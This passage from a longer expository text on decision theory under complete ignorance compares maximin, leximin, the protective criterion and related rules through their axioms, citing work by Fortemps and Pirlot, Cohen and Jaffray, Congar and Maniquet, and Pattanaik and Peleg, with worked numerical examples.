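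Conversely, leximin ranks a above b exactly when some reordering of a's outcomes across states ranks above b under the protective criterion. One such reordering puts a's worst outcome in the state where b has its worst, a's second-worst where b has its second-worst, and so on. Any equal outcomes at the start of the sorted lists then fall in the same states, and the protective criterion ignores them. For f and h, this reordering is (9, 1, 4), which ties with f and ranks above h under the protective criterion. A chooser who wants ties to be transitive must therefore rank f above h, as leximin does.

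Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues call the counting rule "prudent" when players use it to choose strategies in games. They say that prudent behaviour treats all possible cases as equally likely, whereas protective behaviour does not. That claim is a little too strong for leximin, which never calculates an expected value, although it does let one state cancel another.

Fortemps and Pirlot show that the protective criterion is also the same as the "no reason for regret" rule that F. A. Behringer proposed in 1977. This rule ranks a above b if a is better in some state j and, in every state where a is worse than b, a still gives more than b gives in state j. For example, k = (4, 4, 4) ranks above h = (9, 1, 3). k gives 3 more than h in state 2 and 5 less in state 1, but the 4 it gives in state 1 is more than the 1 that h gives in state 2.

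The name suits a division of goods among people better than a decision under ignorance. In a division, someone who gets 4 instead of 9 can see that another person would otherwise have had only 1. In a decision under ignorance, only one state occurs. If it is state 1, a chooser who took k gets 4 instead of 9, and no one else gains from it.

### Which axioms each rule gives up

Maximin, leximin and the protective criterion all satisfy symmetry, strict dominance and convexity, and their strict rankings are transitive. They differ on five other properties.

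| Property | Maximin | Protective criterion | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive ties | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duplication | Yes | Yes | Only if the acts have no outcomes in common |
| Strong dominance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | No | No |

The protective criterion fails continuity on the same example as leximin. It ranks (1/n, 1) above (0, 5) for every n, but it ranks the limit (0, 1) below (0, 5).

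Leximin differs from the protective criterion in that its ties are transitive and it satisfies duplication only for acts with no outcomes in common. Maximin also has transitive ties, but it keeps full duplication, gives up separability and weakens strong dominance to strict dominance. Because leximin restricts duplication, splitting a state can change its ranking. If state 1 becomes two states, f becomes (1, 1, 4, 9) and h becomes (9, 9, 1, 3). Leximin now ranks h above f, because h's second-worst outcome is 3 and f's is 1. The protective criterion still ties them.

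### Convexity when ties are not transitive

Milnor's proof for maximin uses convexity to eliminate an act's best outcome, but it also requires ties to be transitive. Strict convexity, under which an even mixture of two different acts that tie ranks above both, can eliminate the best outcome without that requirement. The protective criterion satisfies strict convexity because, when two different acts tie, their worst outcomes in the states where they differ are equally bad but occur in different states, so mixing the acts improves on both outcomes.

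Start with an act that gives 9 in one state and 1 in seven others.

| Act | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|
| (9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | |
| (5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Average the 9 with a 1 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Average each 5 with a 1 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | Average each 3 with a 1 |

Replacing two unequal outcomes with their average improves an act. By symmetry, (9, 1) ties with (1, 9), so strict convexity ranks (5, 5) above both. Separability allows the same step within a longer act. Repeated averaging therefore turns (9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) into an act that yields 2 in all eight states, and by transitivity the second act ranks above the first. States 2 to 8 are copies of one another in both acts, so duplication reduces the comparison to two states and (2, 2) ranks above (9, 1). With 1,024 states instead of eight, the sure amount falls to about 1.008, and adding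 more states brings it still closer to 1. By dominance, an act with a better worst outcome therefore always ranks higher, however good the other act's best outcome is.

It remains to show that two acts must tie if, in the states where they differ, their worst outcomes are equally bad, as with (9, 1) and (1, 4). If (1, 4) ranked above (9, 1), then by strong dominance (1, 9) would too, which contradicts symmetry because symmetry ties (1, 9) with (9, 1). If (9, 1) ranked above (1, 4), deriving a contradiction would take four steps.

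1. Add a state in which both acts give 2. By separability, (9, 1, 2) ranks above (1, 4, 2).
2. The averaging argument ranks (4, 2) above (9, 1), so (1, 4, 2) ranks above (1, 9, 1).
3. By transitivity, (9, 1, 2) ranks above (1, 9, 1). By strong dominance, so does (9, 1, 9).
4. States 1 and 3 are now copies, so (9, 1) ranks above (1, 9). Symmetry forbids this.

The same reasoning works for any two acts, so the protective criterion is the only complete ranking with transitive strict preferences that satisfies symmetry, duplication, separability, strong dominance and strict convexity. Ordinary convexity would not be enough. Another rule ranks one act above another only if the first is at least as good in every state and better in some, and ties all other pairs. This rule satisfies ordinary convexity and the other four axioms.

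If ties are transitive, ordinary convexity is enough, and the averaging argument leads to leximin. The argument requires duplication only for acts with no outcomes in common, such as the first and last rows of the table, so Maskin's weak duplication is sufficient. Convexity then replaces ordinality and weak pessimism in his theorem.

Convexity also determines whether the rules are cautious or optimistic. In *Maximax, leximax, and the demanding criterion*, Naeve (2000) replaces convexity in Barberà and Jackson's list of axioms with concavity, which requires an even mixture of two equally ranked acts to be no better than either. This change gives maximax instead of maximin, leximax instead of leximin, and a new rule, the *demanding criterion*, instead of the protective criterion.

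The reason is the same mirror symmetry as in Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem. Multiplying every utility by −1 and reversing the ranking turns convexity into concavity but leaves the other axioms unchanged. The mirror image of the protective criterion therefore compares the *best* outcomes in the states where two acts differ. On the running table, like the protective criterion, it ranks f above g and ties both with h. But it ranks h = (9, 1, 3) above k = (4, 4, 4), since 9 is better than 4.

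Naeve describes the change as a move from risk-averse to risk-loving agents, while Mosquera and colleagues call convexity a risk-neutrality property. The ordinary form fits both descriptions, because even the risk-neutral Laplace rule satisfies it. The strict form excludes the Laplace rule, so it assumes some risk aversion. This assumption is still mild by itself, and anyone who prefers a sure 5 to an even gamble between 1 and 9 is likely to find it reasonable. It leads to a preference for a sure 1.008 only when combined with duplication.

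In *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, Congar and Maniquet (2010) arrive at the protective criterion without assuming convexity. They find that it is one of three rules that satisfy their axioms.

### Choosing when ties are not transitive

Intransitive ties don't prevent a choice, because the protective criterion's strict preferences are transitive and every finite menu therefore has at least one act that no other act beats. The unbeaten acts are f and h when f, g and h are available, and g and h when only those two are.

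Adding f therefore excludes g but not h, although g and h tied before. This violates the consistency axiom in Mosquera and colleagues' characterization of maximin. The axiom requires that if any acts chosen from a larger menu are still available in a smaller one, exactly those acts are chosen from the smaller menu. Mosquera and colleagues list continuity and a technical condition on the existence of a solution as axioms that the protective criterion violates for finitely many states, but they should also list consistency.

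The violation is limited, because an act can stop being optimal only if a newly added act beats it, and then some new act is itself optimal. A series of swaps is a more serious worry. A chooser who holds f might exchange it for h, since they tie, and then exchange h for g, which is worse than f in state 2 and no better in any state. To avoid this, the chooser has to remember that f was available or refuse to swap acts that merely tie.

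If f and h were equally good, anything worse than f would also be worse than h. Under the protective criterion, however, a tie can instead mean that each act protects against a different bad state and the chooser has no reason to care more about one of those states than the other. Making g slightly better or worse doesn't give the chooser such a reason. Fortemps and Pirlot show that ties can fail to be transitive even with only two states. The act (0.8, 0.4) ties with (0.4, 0.5), which ties with (0.5, 0.4), but the first act ranks above the third.

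The difference between the protective criterion and leximin matters less if the chooser can randomize. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues study games in which a player can mix strategies and the states are an opponent's possible moves. In one example, the player's two strategies give payoffs of (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) across the opponent's three moves.

| Weight on first strategy | Expected utilities | Protective criterion | Leximin |
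|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | (1.75, 1.25, 1.75) | Tied for second | Second |
| ¾ | (1.25, 1.75, 1.25) | Tied for second | Third |
| ½ | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | First | First |

The two rules disagree about the first two mixtures because 1.25 occurs once in one and twice in the other. But both rules choose the even mixture. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues prove that the two rules always make the same choice in finite games. If two mixtures with different expected utilities tie under the protective criterion, mixing them gives a mixture better than both, so neither is the best. The best mixture therefore beats every mixture with different expected utilities, and leximin agrees with all of those strict rankings.

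In the running table, the best mixture puts weight 8/11 on f and 3/11 on h. Its expected utilities are about (3.18, 3.18, 7.36), and all three rules choose it alone. Maximin doesn't always select a single mixture. In another example from Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues, the two strategies give (−1, −2, −1) and (−5, −2, 0). Every mixture with a weight of at least ¾ on the first strategy has a worst outcome of −2, so maximin selects them all. The protective criterion ignores the shared −2 and chooses the first strategy alone.

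Like Milnor's convexity axiom, these results require the chooser to value a randomized act by its expected utility in each state. Someone who evaluates the act only after the randomization still has either f or h, and the rules disagree again.

### Fortemps and Pirlot's common framework

Fortemps and Pirlot characterize the three rules without convexity. They measure each outcome from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success) and ask how a ranking changes when outcomes get worse. All three characterizations use two axioms.

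*Translation invariance* requires that adding the same amount to every outcome of both acts leave their ranking unchanged, as long as every utility stays between 0 and 1.

*Strong reversal* applies when an act a ranks at least as high as an act b and b has no outcome of 0. It requires that, for every state, making a's outcome bad enough in that state alone makes b rank strictly above a.

The other axioms differ from rule to rule.

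| Rule | Form of weak reversal | Form of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | If a is at least as good as b, b can catch up through a change to a in any single state | None |
| Protective criterion | The same, but only for states where b's outcome is above 0 | By state |
| Leximin | If a is at least as good as b, b can catch up if a can get worse in every state | By rank |

"Catch up" means that b becomes at least as good as a when a's outcomes are lowered, or left unchanged if the acts already tie. To see how the three forms differ, let a = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and b = (0, 0, 0.5), so that all three rules rank a higher. Suppose one of a's outcomes is then reduced to 0.

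| Changed act | Maximin | Protective criterion | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Ties with b | Above b | Above b |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Ties with b | Ties with b | Above b |

Under maximin, b no longer ranks below a if a fails completely in any one state. Under the protective criterion, this happens only if a fails in a state where b does not. Under leximin, b ranks below a in both cases, because a has one failure and b has two.

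The proofs all use the same short argument. Suppose that a's worst outcome is 0.2 and b's is 0.3. Subtracting 0.2 from every outcome lowers a's worst outcome to 0 and leaves all of b's outcomes above 0. If a still ranked at least as high as b, strong reversal would require that lowering a's outcome in *any* state could put b ahead. But a's outcome can't go any lower in the state where it is already 0, so b must rank above a. For the protective criterion, the same argument applies after both acts' outcomes are raised to 1 in every state where they agree. For leximin, it applies after the equal outcomes at the start of the sorted lists are raised to 1. The weak reversal axioms then settle the remaining ties.

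The theorems also require the rule to compare acts. A rule that never ranks any act at least as high as another satisfies all of these axioms trivially, because each axiom applies only when one act is ranked at least as high as another.

Fortemps and Pirlot explain that ordinality already implies most of translation invariance, even though translation invariance involves adding numbers and ordinality uses only the order of outcomes. Adding the same amount to every outcome preserves their order, so the ranking can't change. The exception is a shift that moves an outcome to exactly 0 or 1, the ends of the scale. The proof depends on such a shift because the reversal axioms restrict the ranking mainly at 0.

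Fortemps and Pirlot illustrate the rules with three profiles, a, b and c, which all give 0.3 in state 2. In state 1, a gives 0.8, b gives 0.3 and c gives 0.7. In state 3, a and b both give 0.9, while c gives 0.4. Fortemps and Pirlot state that the protective criterion ranks c first and ties a with b, and that leximin ranks c above a and a above b, but their own definitions give a different answer.

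| Pair | States where they differ | Worst outcomes in those states | Sorted lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0.8 and 0.3 | (0.3, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) |
| a and c | 1 and 3 | 0.8 and 0.4 | (0.3, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.7) |
| c and b | 1 and 3 | 0.4 and 0.3 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) |

Leximin and the protective criterion both rank a above c and c above b, while maximin ties all three at 0.3. The printed ranking would be correct for a = (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) and b = (0.3, 0.3, 0.8), with c unchanged. These profiles would also illustrate the comparison better, because each rule would give a different result. The error in the printed ranking doesn't affect the theorems.

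### Independence by state and independence by rank

Independence by state is separability, under which the chooser can ignore states where two acts have the same outcome. *Independence by rank* applies the same idea to positions in the sorted lists. For example, if two acts have equally bad worst outcomes, changing both outcomes to the same new value doesn't affect how the chooser ranks the acts, even if those outcomes occur in different states.

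Fortemps and Pirlot use the acts (0.2, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) to show that the protective criterion violates independence by rank. The acts differ in every state and both have a worst outcome of 0.2, so they tie. Raising one 0.2 in each act to 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.4). These acts agree in state 1, so the criterion compares only states 2 and 3, where the worst outcomes are 0.2 and 0.3, and it ranks the second act higher. Leximin ranks the second act higher both before and after the change, because the first act always has one more outcome of 0.2.

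For rules that satisfy translation invariance and strong reversal, independence by rank implies independence by state, but the reverse does not hold. Independence by rank is also stronger than the rank separability in Sakamoto's theorem, which requires a rule to ignore an outcome only if both acts give it in the same state and it has the same rank in each.

The two forms of independence need different justifications. When f and g both give 1 in state 1, the choice between them makes no difference if state 1 occurs, which is a good reason to ignore that state. But when f = (1, 4, 9) gives 1 in state 1 and h = (9, 1, 3) gives 1 in state 2, the choice between them matters in both states. Cancelling the two outcomes of 1 means treating one bad state as balancing another, and whether they balance depends on how many states the description contains. If state 1 is split into two, f has two outcomes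 of 1 and h has one, so only one of f's can be cancelled.

Counting makes more sense in some of the problems that Fortemps and Pirlot consider. When they assign five tasks to five workers, the number of dissatisfied workers is a fact about the assignment, so there is a reason to count them, as leximin does. In a decision under complete ignorance, however, the number of bad states may only reflect how someone chose to divide up the possibilities.

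Fortemps and Pirlot offer their axioms only as answers to "What if?" questions, which is a sensible way to read strong reversal in particular, because it would be very demanding as a principle of rationality. Suppose one act gives 1 in each of a thousand states and another gives 0.01 in each. Under strong reversal, a bad enough outcome in a single state must make the first act worse than the second, even though the first would still be far better in the other 999. The Laplace rule violates this axiom, and anyone who finds the rule's answer reasonable here has no reason to accept the axiom.

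## Cohen and Jaffray on ignorance without transitive indifference

The protective criterion can satisfy both duplication and strong dominance because its ties are not transitive. Eight years before Barberà and Jackson characterized this criterion, Jaffray and Cohen (1980) argued in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance* that every rational rule for complete ignorance has intransitive ties. They require choices to stay the same when the chooser redescribes the states and to satisfy a demanding form of dominance. They found that, under these requirements, the best and worst outcomes almost entirely determine choices.

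### Events instead of states

Cohen and Jaffray's theory starts from an *atomless Boolean algebra* of events rather than a list of states, according to Cohen, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2011) in *Tribute to Jean-Yves Jaffray*. In a Boolean algebra, if A and B are events, so are "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". The algebra is atomless if every possible event divides into smaller possible events. For example, rain divides into light and heavy rain, light rain into morning and afternoon rain, and so on without end. So any list of states can be made finer. To get a table, the chooser divides the possibilities finely enough that each act has one outcome in each part, and there are many ways to do this.

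The axioms have three parts:

- **Invariance.** The choice between two acts does not depend on how the chooser divides the possibilities into states. This covers relabelling states as well as splitting them.
- **Monotonicity.** Better outcomes never count against an act, and an act that dominates another ranks strictly higher.
- **Transitive strict preference.** If a ranks above b and b ranks above c, then a ranks above c. Ties need not be transitive.

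Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, explain what invariance assumes about the chooser's information. Each event is certain, impossible or undetermined, and undetermined events do not differ in degree. Assigning equal probabilities assumes more information than this. Suppose p is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Spreading probability evenly over p gives a probability of about 0.71 that p² is below ½, while spreading it evenly over p² gives 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about p knows nothing about p² either, and has no reason to prefer one calculation to the other.

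### Three bets on the weather

A betting example in Wakker's *Dempster Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance* (2000) shows why invariance and strong dominance rule out transitive indifference. The example also applies to the holiday in a secret place.

| Bet | Dry | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On dry weather | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On light rain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
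| On any rain | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bet on dry weather ties with the bet on light rain, because swapping the labels of those two states swaps the bets. The bet on dry weather also ties with the bet on any rain, because light and heavy rain are copies of one state in that comparison. The chooser can merge them, and the two bets again differ only in their labels. But the bet on any rain dominates the bet on light rain, so it ranks higher.

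No personal probabilities fit these preferences. The ties would require dry weather to be as probable as light rain, and also as probable as light and heavy rain together. Heavy rain would then have probability zero, so adding it to a bet could not improve the bet.

Ties under the protective criterion can be intransitive even when the differences between outcomes are easy to notice. For example, h = (9, 1, 3) ties with both (1, 9, 9) and (1, 2, 9), although those two differ by 7 in state 2, which is far too much to go unnoticed. The more familiar intransitive ties come from differences too small to notice, as when a person may not taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee but can easily taste a hundred.

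### Extremes first, events second

Jaffray and Cohen conclude that, to a first approximation, only an act's best and worst outcomes count. Cohen and colleagues write this approximation as a Hurwicz score. In Jaffray's later models, the score's weight α can depend on the two outcomes. The states in which an act gives its outcomes have only a second-order effect, which never outweighs a difference in the extremes.

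Arrow and Hurwicz used a chain of ties to show that only an act's best and worst outcomes matter, but their argument fails if ties are not transitive. A chain of strict preferences gives almost the same result. Suppose that one act ranks above another whenever, after some relabelling of its states, it is better in every state. Adding 0.2 to every outcome of (1, 1, 9) then gives (1.2, 1.2, 9.2), which ranks above the original act.

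1. (1.2, 1.2, 9.2) ranks above (9.1, 9.1, 1.1). States 1 and 2 are copies, so this is a comparison of (1.2, 9.2) with (9.1, 1.1). Relabelling turns the first act into (9.2, 1.2), which is better in both states.
2. (9.1, 9.1, 1.1) ranks above (1, 9, 9), because relabelling turns it into (1.1, 9.1, 9.1).
3. By transitivity, (1.2, 1.2, 9.2) ranks above (1, 9, 9).

Each step uses up part of the bonus, but the bonus can be as small as we like. If we add a millionth to g = (1, 2, 9) in every state, g therefore ranks above f = (1, 4, 9), although f is still better by almost 2 in state 2. Without the bonus, f ranks above g because f dominates g.

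If indifference were transitive, events would lose even this small role, and f and g would tie. Cohen and Jaffray draw this contrast with Arrow and Hurwicz, whose axioms give events no role at all. Dropping transitivity has a small but valuable practical benefit, since the chooser no longer has to treat a dominated act as equal to the act that dominates it.

### Independence and the loss of moderation

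The axioms so far let the chooser give any weights to the best and worst outcomes. Savage's independence axiom, which is the same as separability, removes most of that freedom.

A Hurwicz chooser with α = ½ ranks (5, 5) above (1, 8), because their scores are 5 and 4.5. Adding a third state in which both acts give 0 changes the scores to 2.5 and 4, which reverses the ranking. No second-order correction can repair this, because the differences in score are large. Maximin has a milder problem, since it also ranks (5, 5) higher in the two-state case but ties the acts at 0 in the three-state case. It only needs a tie-breaker that ignores the shared 0, which the protective criterion supplies.

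Cohen and Jaffray (1983), in *Approximations of rational criteria under complete ignorance and the independence axiom*, make the idea of a repair precise by using approximation to define what it means for a rule to *almost* have a property. In this sense, rational rules almost depend on the best and worst outcomes alone, they are almost continuous, and their ties can be almost transitive. But if a rational rule also satisfies independence and its ties are almost transitive, then maximin or maximax approximates it, at least partly.

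The protective criterion is a clear example. Maximin has transitive ties, is continuous, and never ranks two acts in the opposite order to the protective criterion. The tribute to Jaffray states the result more simply, as leaving only maximin and maximax. That can't be literally correct, because maximin violates independence, so the more careful 1983 wording is more reliable.

The qualification "at least partly" matters because a chooser's attitude can change with the level of the outcomes. *Complete ignorance and independence axiom* (1986) allows acts to be incomparable and finds that the chooser then has zones of pure optimism, pure pessimism or indecision. For example, a rule could first compare losses by the protective criterion and then, if two acts have the same loss in every state, compare their gains by the best outcome in the states where they differ. This rule satisfies independence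 and its strict preferences are transitive, but a chooser who follows it is purely pessimistic about losses and purely optimistic about gains.

### Congar and Maniquet's three rules

Congar and Maniquet remove the zones by adding *scale invariance*. If this axiom works like Milnor's linearity, adding the same amount to every outcome can't change a ranking, so a chooser can't treat gains and losses differently. Their other axioms are transitive strict preference, independence, duplication and a strong version of dominance. Exactly three rules satisfy all five:

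- The **protective criterion**.
- The **hazardous criterion**, another name for Naeve's demanding criterion, which looks at best outcomes instead of worst.
- The **neutral criterion** ranks one act above another only if both of the other criteria do.

The three rules agree about f, g and h, so the table adds k = (4, 4, 4).

| Acts compared | Protective | Hazardous | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = (1, 4, 9) and g = (1, 2, 9) | f | f | f |
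| f and h = (9, 1, 3) | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| g and h | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| k and f | k | f | Tie |
| k and g | k | g | Tie |
| k and h | k | h | Tie |
| Unbeaten when all four are available | k | f and h | f, h and k |

The acts k and f differ in states 1 and 3. Act k gives 4 in both, while f gives 1 in state 1 and 9 in state 3, so k has the better worst outcome and f has the better best outcome.

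A short argument shows why none of the three attitudes is moderate. Suppose a chooser ranks a sure 0.9 above (1, 0). Few people would object to that if they knew nothing about the states. By scale invariance, the chooser must then rank a sure 0.81 above (0.9, 0).

| Act | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0) | Replace 1 and a 0 with two outcomes of 0.9 |
| (0.81, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81) | Replace each 0.9 and a 0 with two outcomes of 0.81 |

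If the chooser treats all states alike, each replacement is an improvement by independence. The last act then ranks above the first by transitivity, and a sure 0.81 ranks above (1, 0) by duplication. With more states the chooser can repeat the step, and after 44 rounds the sure amount is below 0.01. So a chooser who prefers even one sure amount below 1 to the uncertain act must prefer every sure amount above 0 to it.

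A symmetric argument shows that a chooser who ranks (1, 0) above some sure amount greater than 0 must rank it above every sure amount less than 1. The only other possibility is a neutral chooser, who ranks (1, 0) equally with every sure amount between 0 and 1. The axioms therefore rule out a Hurwicz chooser with α = 0.3, who prefers a sure 0.9 to (1, 0) and prefers (1, 0) to a sure 0.1.

Milnor needed convexity to reach extreme caution, and Maskin needed ordinality. Here a single cautious preference is enough, even though utilities still measure differences and the chooser hasn't committed to caution in general. The result comes mostly from applying independence and duplication together. The Laplace rule satisfies independence but avoids the conclusion because it gives less weight to a gain in one state out of four than to the same gain in one state out of two.

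The dominance axiom in the theorem has to be stronger than strong dominance as defined so far. The rule that ranks one act above another only when the first dominates the second, and ties all other pairs, satisfies strong dominance and the other four axioms, but it isn't one of the three. The neutral criterion makes more comparisons than this rule. For example, it ranks (2, 5, 10) above h = (9, 1, 3) because its worst and best outcomes are both better, although h is better by 7 in state 1. Dominance after relabelling, as in the argument about extremes, would require this preference, since (10, 2, 5) is better than h in every state.

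If the neutral criterion also favoured an act with a better worst outcome and an equally good best one, strict preference would not be transitive. The acts (9, 3, 5), (2, 9, 5) and (9, 1, 9) show this when each pair is compared only in the states where the two acts differ. The first act would be preferred to the second, because both have a best outcome of 9 and their worst outcomes are 3 and 2. The second would be preferred to the third, because both again have a best outcome of 9 and their worst outcomes are 2 and 1. But the first and third differ only in states 2 and 3, where the first gives 3 and 5 and the third gives 1 and 9. The first has the better worst outcome and the third has the better best one, so they would tie.

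Real people may not satisfy scale invariance. Cohen and colleagues describe experiments from 1987 in which Cohen, Jaffray and Tanios Saïd measured the same people's attitudes towards gains and losses when no probabilities were given, and found no correlation between the two. Being cautious about gains and daring about losses isn't obviously irrational, and a rule that describes it needs zones.

### What intransitive ties cost

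Intransitive ties cause trouble only when there are three or more options. A chooser who accepts swaps between tied acts can then end up with a dominated one, for example by exchanging f for h and then h for g.

But such losses are limited, because acts that tie under the protective criterion have equally bad worst outcomes, and a strictly preferred act never has a worse one. A series of acceptable swaps therefore can't lower the worst outcome, so it can't leave the chooser worse off in every state. A trader can't extract a fixed fee by offering f in exchange for g either. A fee of 0.01 turns f into (0.99, 3.99, 8.99), which ranks below g because its worst outcome is below 1. Events affect the ranking too little for the chooser to pay a fixed fee for them.

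The neutral criterion lacks this protection. It ties f with (0, 10, 10), which has a worse worst outcome and a better best one, and it ties (0, 10, 10) with a sure 0.5. A chooser can therefore go from f to an act that is worse in every state by making two swaps between tied acts. The criterion's ties are far from transitive, and it satisfies independence without resembling maximin or maximax. A defender of intransitive ties would do better to defend the protective or hazardous criterion.

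Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) observe that people facing ambiguous events sometimes violate completeness and transitivity because the events are hard to predict. This explains the violations but doesn't justify them. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that a rational chooser under ambiguity should aim for robustness. Whether an option is robust depends on the other options, so Nehring thinks such a chooser may legitimately violate the usual requirements of consistent choice. On this view, a chooser can reasonably reject g but keep h when f is on the menu, since the comparison with f shows only that choosing g gives up something for nothing.

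Wakker objects to how Cohen and Jaffray interpret the ties. Like many writers on imprecise probabilities, they say that a chooser without enough information has an indeterminate preference, which a forced choice doesn't reveal. Wakker replies that this disconnects preference from choice, the only thing an observer can see. The theory then needs other evidence, such as introspection or conversation with the chooser, to show which choices express a preference.

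Further choices can supply some of that evidence. If f and h tie under the protective criterion, adding 0.01 to every outcome of h makes it rank above f, as it would if the acts were exactly equal in value. But raising h's outcome in state 3 from 3 to 4 leaves them tied, which would not happen if they were exactly equal. An observer who offers both improvements can therefore distinguish such a tie from exact equality, provided the chooser doesn't always break ties in favour of the same act.

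Wakker prefers to keep transitivity and give up strong dominance, so that the bets on light rain and on any rain tie. He argues that this loss is less strange than it looks, because expected utility also ignores improvements in states with zero probability. If a bet already wins in light rain, making it win in heavy rain too still leaves it undetermined whether the chooser will win, so heavy rain is like a state with zero probability. The comparison is weak, however, because a bet on a zero-probability state alone is worthless. A Hurwicz chooser with α above 0 values a bet on heavy rain alone, despite ignoring heavy rain when it is added to a bet on light rain.

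Transitive ties make it easier to combine ignorance with partial knowledge. Jaffray and Wakker describe a shopkeeper who wonders what kind of television the last customer of the day will buy. Of the customers, 60% own a low-priced set, 30% a medium-priced one and 10% a high-priced one, and people buy either in the same range or in the next one up. If selling a low-, medium- or high-priced set is worth 2, 4 or 9 and α = ½, the three groups score 3, 6.5 and 9, and their average weighted by group size is 4.65. This calculation needs a score for each group, and second-order effects don't have one. Jaffray and Wakker leave those effects out of this model by assuming complete and transitive preferences.

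Gustafsson challenges the idea that tied acts might be incomparable. If two acts have the same outcomes in different states, and no state is more probable than another, then each advantage of one act is exactly matched by an advantage of the other. He therefore sees no rational basis for denying that the acts are equally good. If he is right, f is exactly as good as its reordering (9, 1, 4), which dominates h, so the protective criterion is wrong to tie f with h.

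A defender of the protective criterion has to deny that the advantages match. In Gustafsson's argument, a gain of 8 in one state cancels a loss of 8 in another, but someone who accepts duplication can reply that either state could just as well have been split into two.

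## Ranking acts by their sets of possible outcomes

We can avoid disputes about how to divide the possibilities into states if we drop states and describe each act only by its set of possible outcomes. A set lists each outcome once, so (1, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 9) both become {1, 9}.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of the Lexicographic Maximin Extension of an Ordering* (Pattanaik and Peleg, 1984) defends ranking acts by their sets of possible outcomes when a list of states would be arbitrary or unmanageable. A farmer, for example, could divide a season's possible rainfall into states in many ways. In another of the paper's examples, a committee picks a shortlist from which a large electorate will choose the winner. A committee member could treat every possible pattern of votes as a state, but it is far easier to treat each shortlist as a set of possible winners.

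Splitting or relabelling states does not change an act's set of possible outcomes, so every rule for ranking these sets satisfies duplication and symmetry between states. But every such rule violates strong dominance. Pattanaik and Peleg give the example of the acts (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2). The second is better in state 1 and equally good in the others, but both have the outcome set {0, 2}, so any rule for ranking sets ties them.

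### Leximin for sets

Leximin for sets compares the worst outcomes of two sets. If these are equally good, it removes them and compares the worst of what remains, and so on. If one set is emptied first, the other ranks higher, so {1, 4} ranks above {1}. The acts f, g and h have the outcome sets {1, 4, 9}, {1, 2, 9} and {1, 3, 9}, so the rule ranks f above h and h above g, as leximin with states does. The two versions can give different rankings only if an act has the same outcome in more than one state.

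Pattanaik and Peleg prove that if there are at least four outcomes and no two are equally good, leximin is the only ordering of sets that satisfies four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gärdenfors principle | Adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything makes it worse. | {4, 9} ranks above {4}, and {4} ranks above {1, 4}. |
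| Neutrality | Only the order of the outcomes in the two sets matters. | {2} compares with {1, 9} in the same way as {8} does. |
| Strong Fishburn monotonicity | If two sets have no outcome in common, adding the same new outcome to both does not change their ranking. | {4, 9} compares with {2, 9} in the same way as {4} does with {2}. |
| Extension | If one set ranks above another, it still does after the chooser adds to both an outcome worse than everything in either. | {9} ranks above {4, 9}, so {1, 9} ranks above {1, 4, 9}. |

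Neutrality is the counterpart of ordinality, and the last two axioms are limited forms of separability. The main step of the proof, which needs no more than four outcomes, shows that a sure outcome is ranked above any pair with one better and one worse outcome.

1. By the Gärdenfors principle, {2} ranks above {1, 2}, which ranks above {1}. Strong Fishburn monotonicity then ranks {2, 9} above {1, 9}.
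2. By the Gärdenfors principle, {9} ranks above {4, 9}. Extension then ranks {1, 9} above {1, 4, 9}.
3. By transitivity, {2, 9} ranks above {1, 4, 9}. Strong Fishburn monotonicity allows the chooser to remove the 9, so {2} ranks above {1, 4}.

Neutrality extends this to every case where the outcomes have the same order, so a sure 1.01 ranks above {1, 1,000,000}. The rankings of larger sets follow. For example, {2, 3} ranks above {2}, which ranks above {1, 9}, which ranks above {1, 4, 9}. If two sets have the same worst outcome, extension implies that they rank in the same order as the sets of their other outcomes.

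The list has no counterpart to Maskin's weak pessimism, because extension already favours caution. If the axiom instead covers added outcomes that are *better* than everything in either set, the four axioms characterize leximax.

When some outcomes are equally good, Pattanaik and Peleg add a fifth axiom, *union*. If a sure outcome ranks above each of two sets, it must also rank above their union. For instance, if {4} ranks above both {1, 9} and {2, 9}, it must rank above {1, 2, 9}. The axiom follows from the other four when no two outcomes are equally good, but Pattanaik and Peleg leave open whether the general theorem needs it.

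The general rule also counts equally good outcomes separately, which is awkward. Suppose a cash prize and a voucher are each worth 4 to the chooser. An act that might give the cash, the voucher or a prize worth 9 has the list (4, 4, 9), and it ranks below an act that might give only the cash or the 9, whose list is (4, 9). If the chooser had described the cash and the voucher as one outcome, the acts would have tied. So although describing acts by sets stops the ranking from depending on how states are divided, the ranking now depends in the same arbitrary way on how outcomes are divided.

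### When a dominated act ranks higher

As sets of possible outcomes, the acts (1, 1, 9) and (1, 4, 9) become {1, 9} and {1, 4, 9}. To compare sets of different sizes, Pattanaik and Peleg give every outcome a positive utility, list each set from worst to best, and add zeros to the end of the shorter list. The lists are then (1, 9, 0) and (1, 4, 9). They first differ in the second place, where 9 is greater than 4, so {1, 9} ranks higher. Yet the second act is better than the first in state 2 and equal to it in the other two states.

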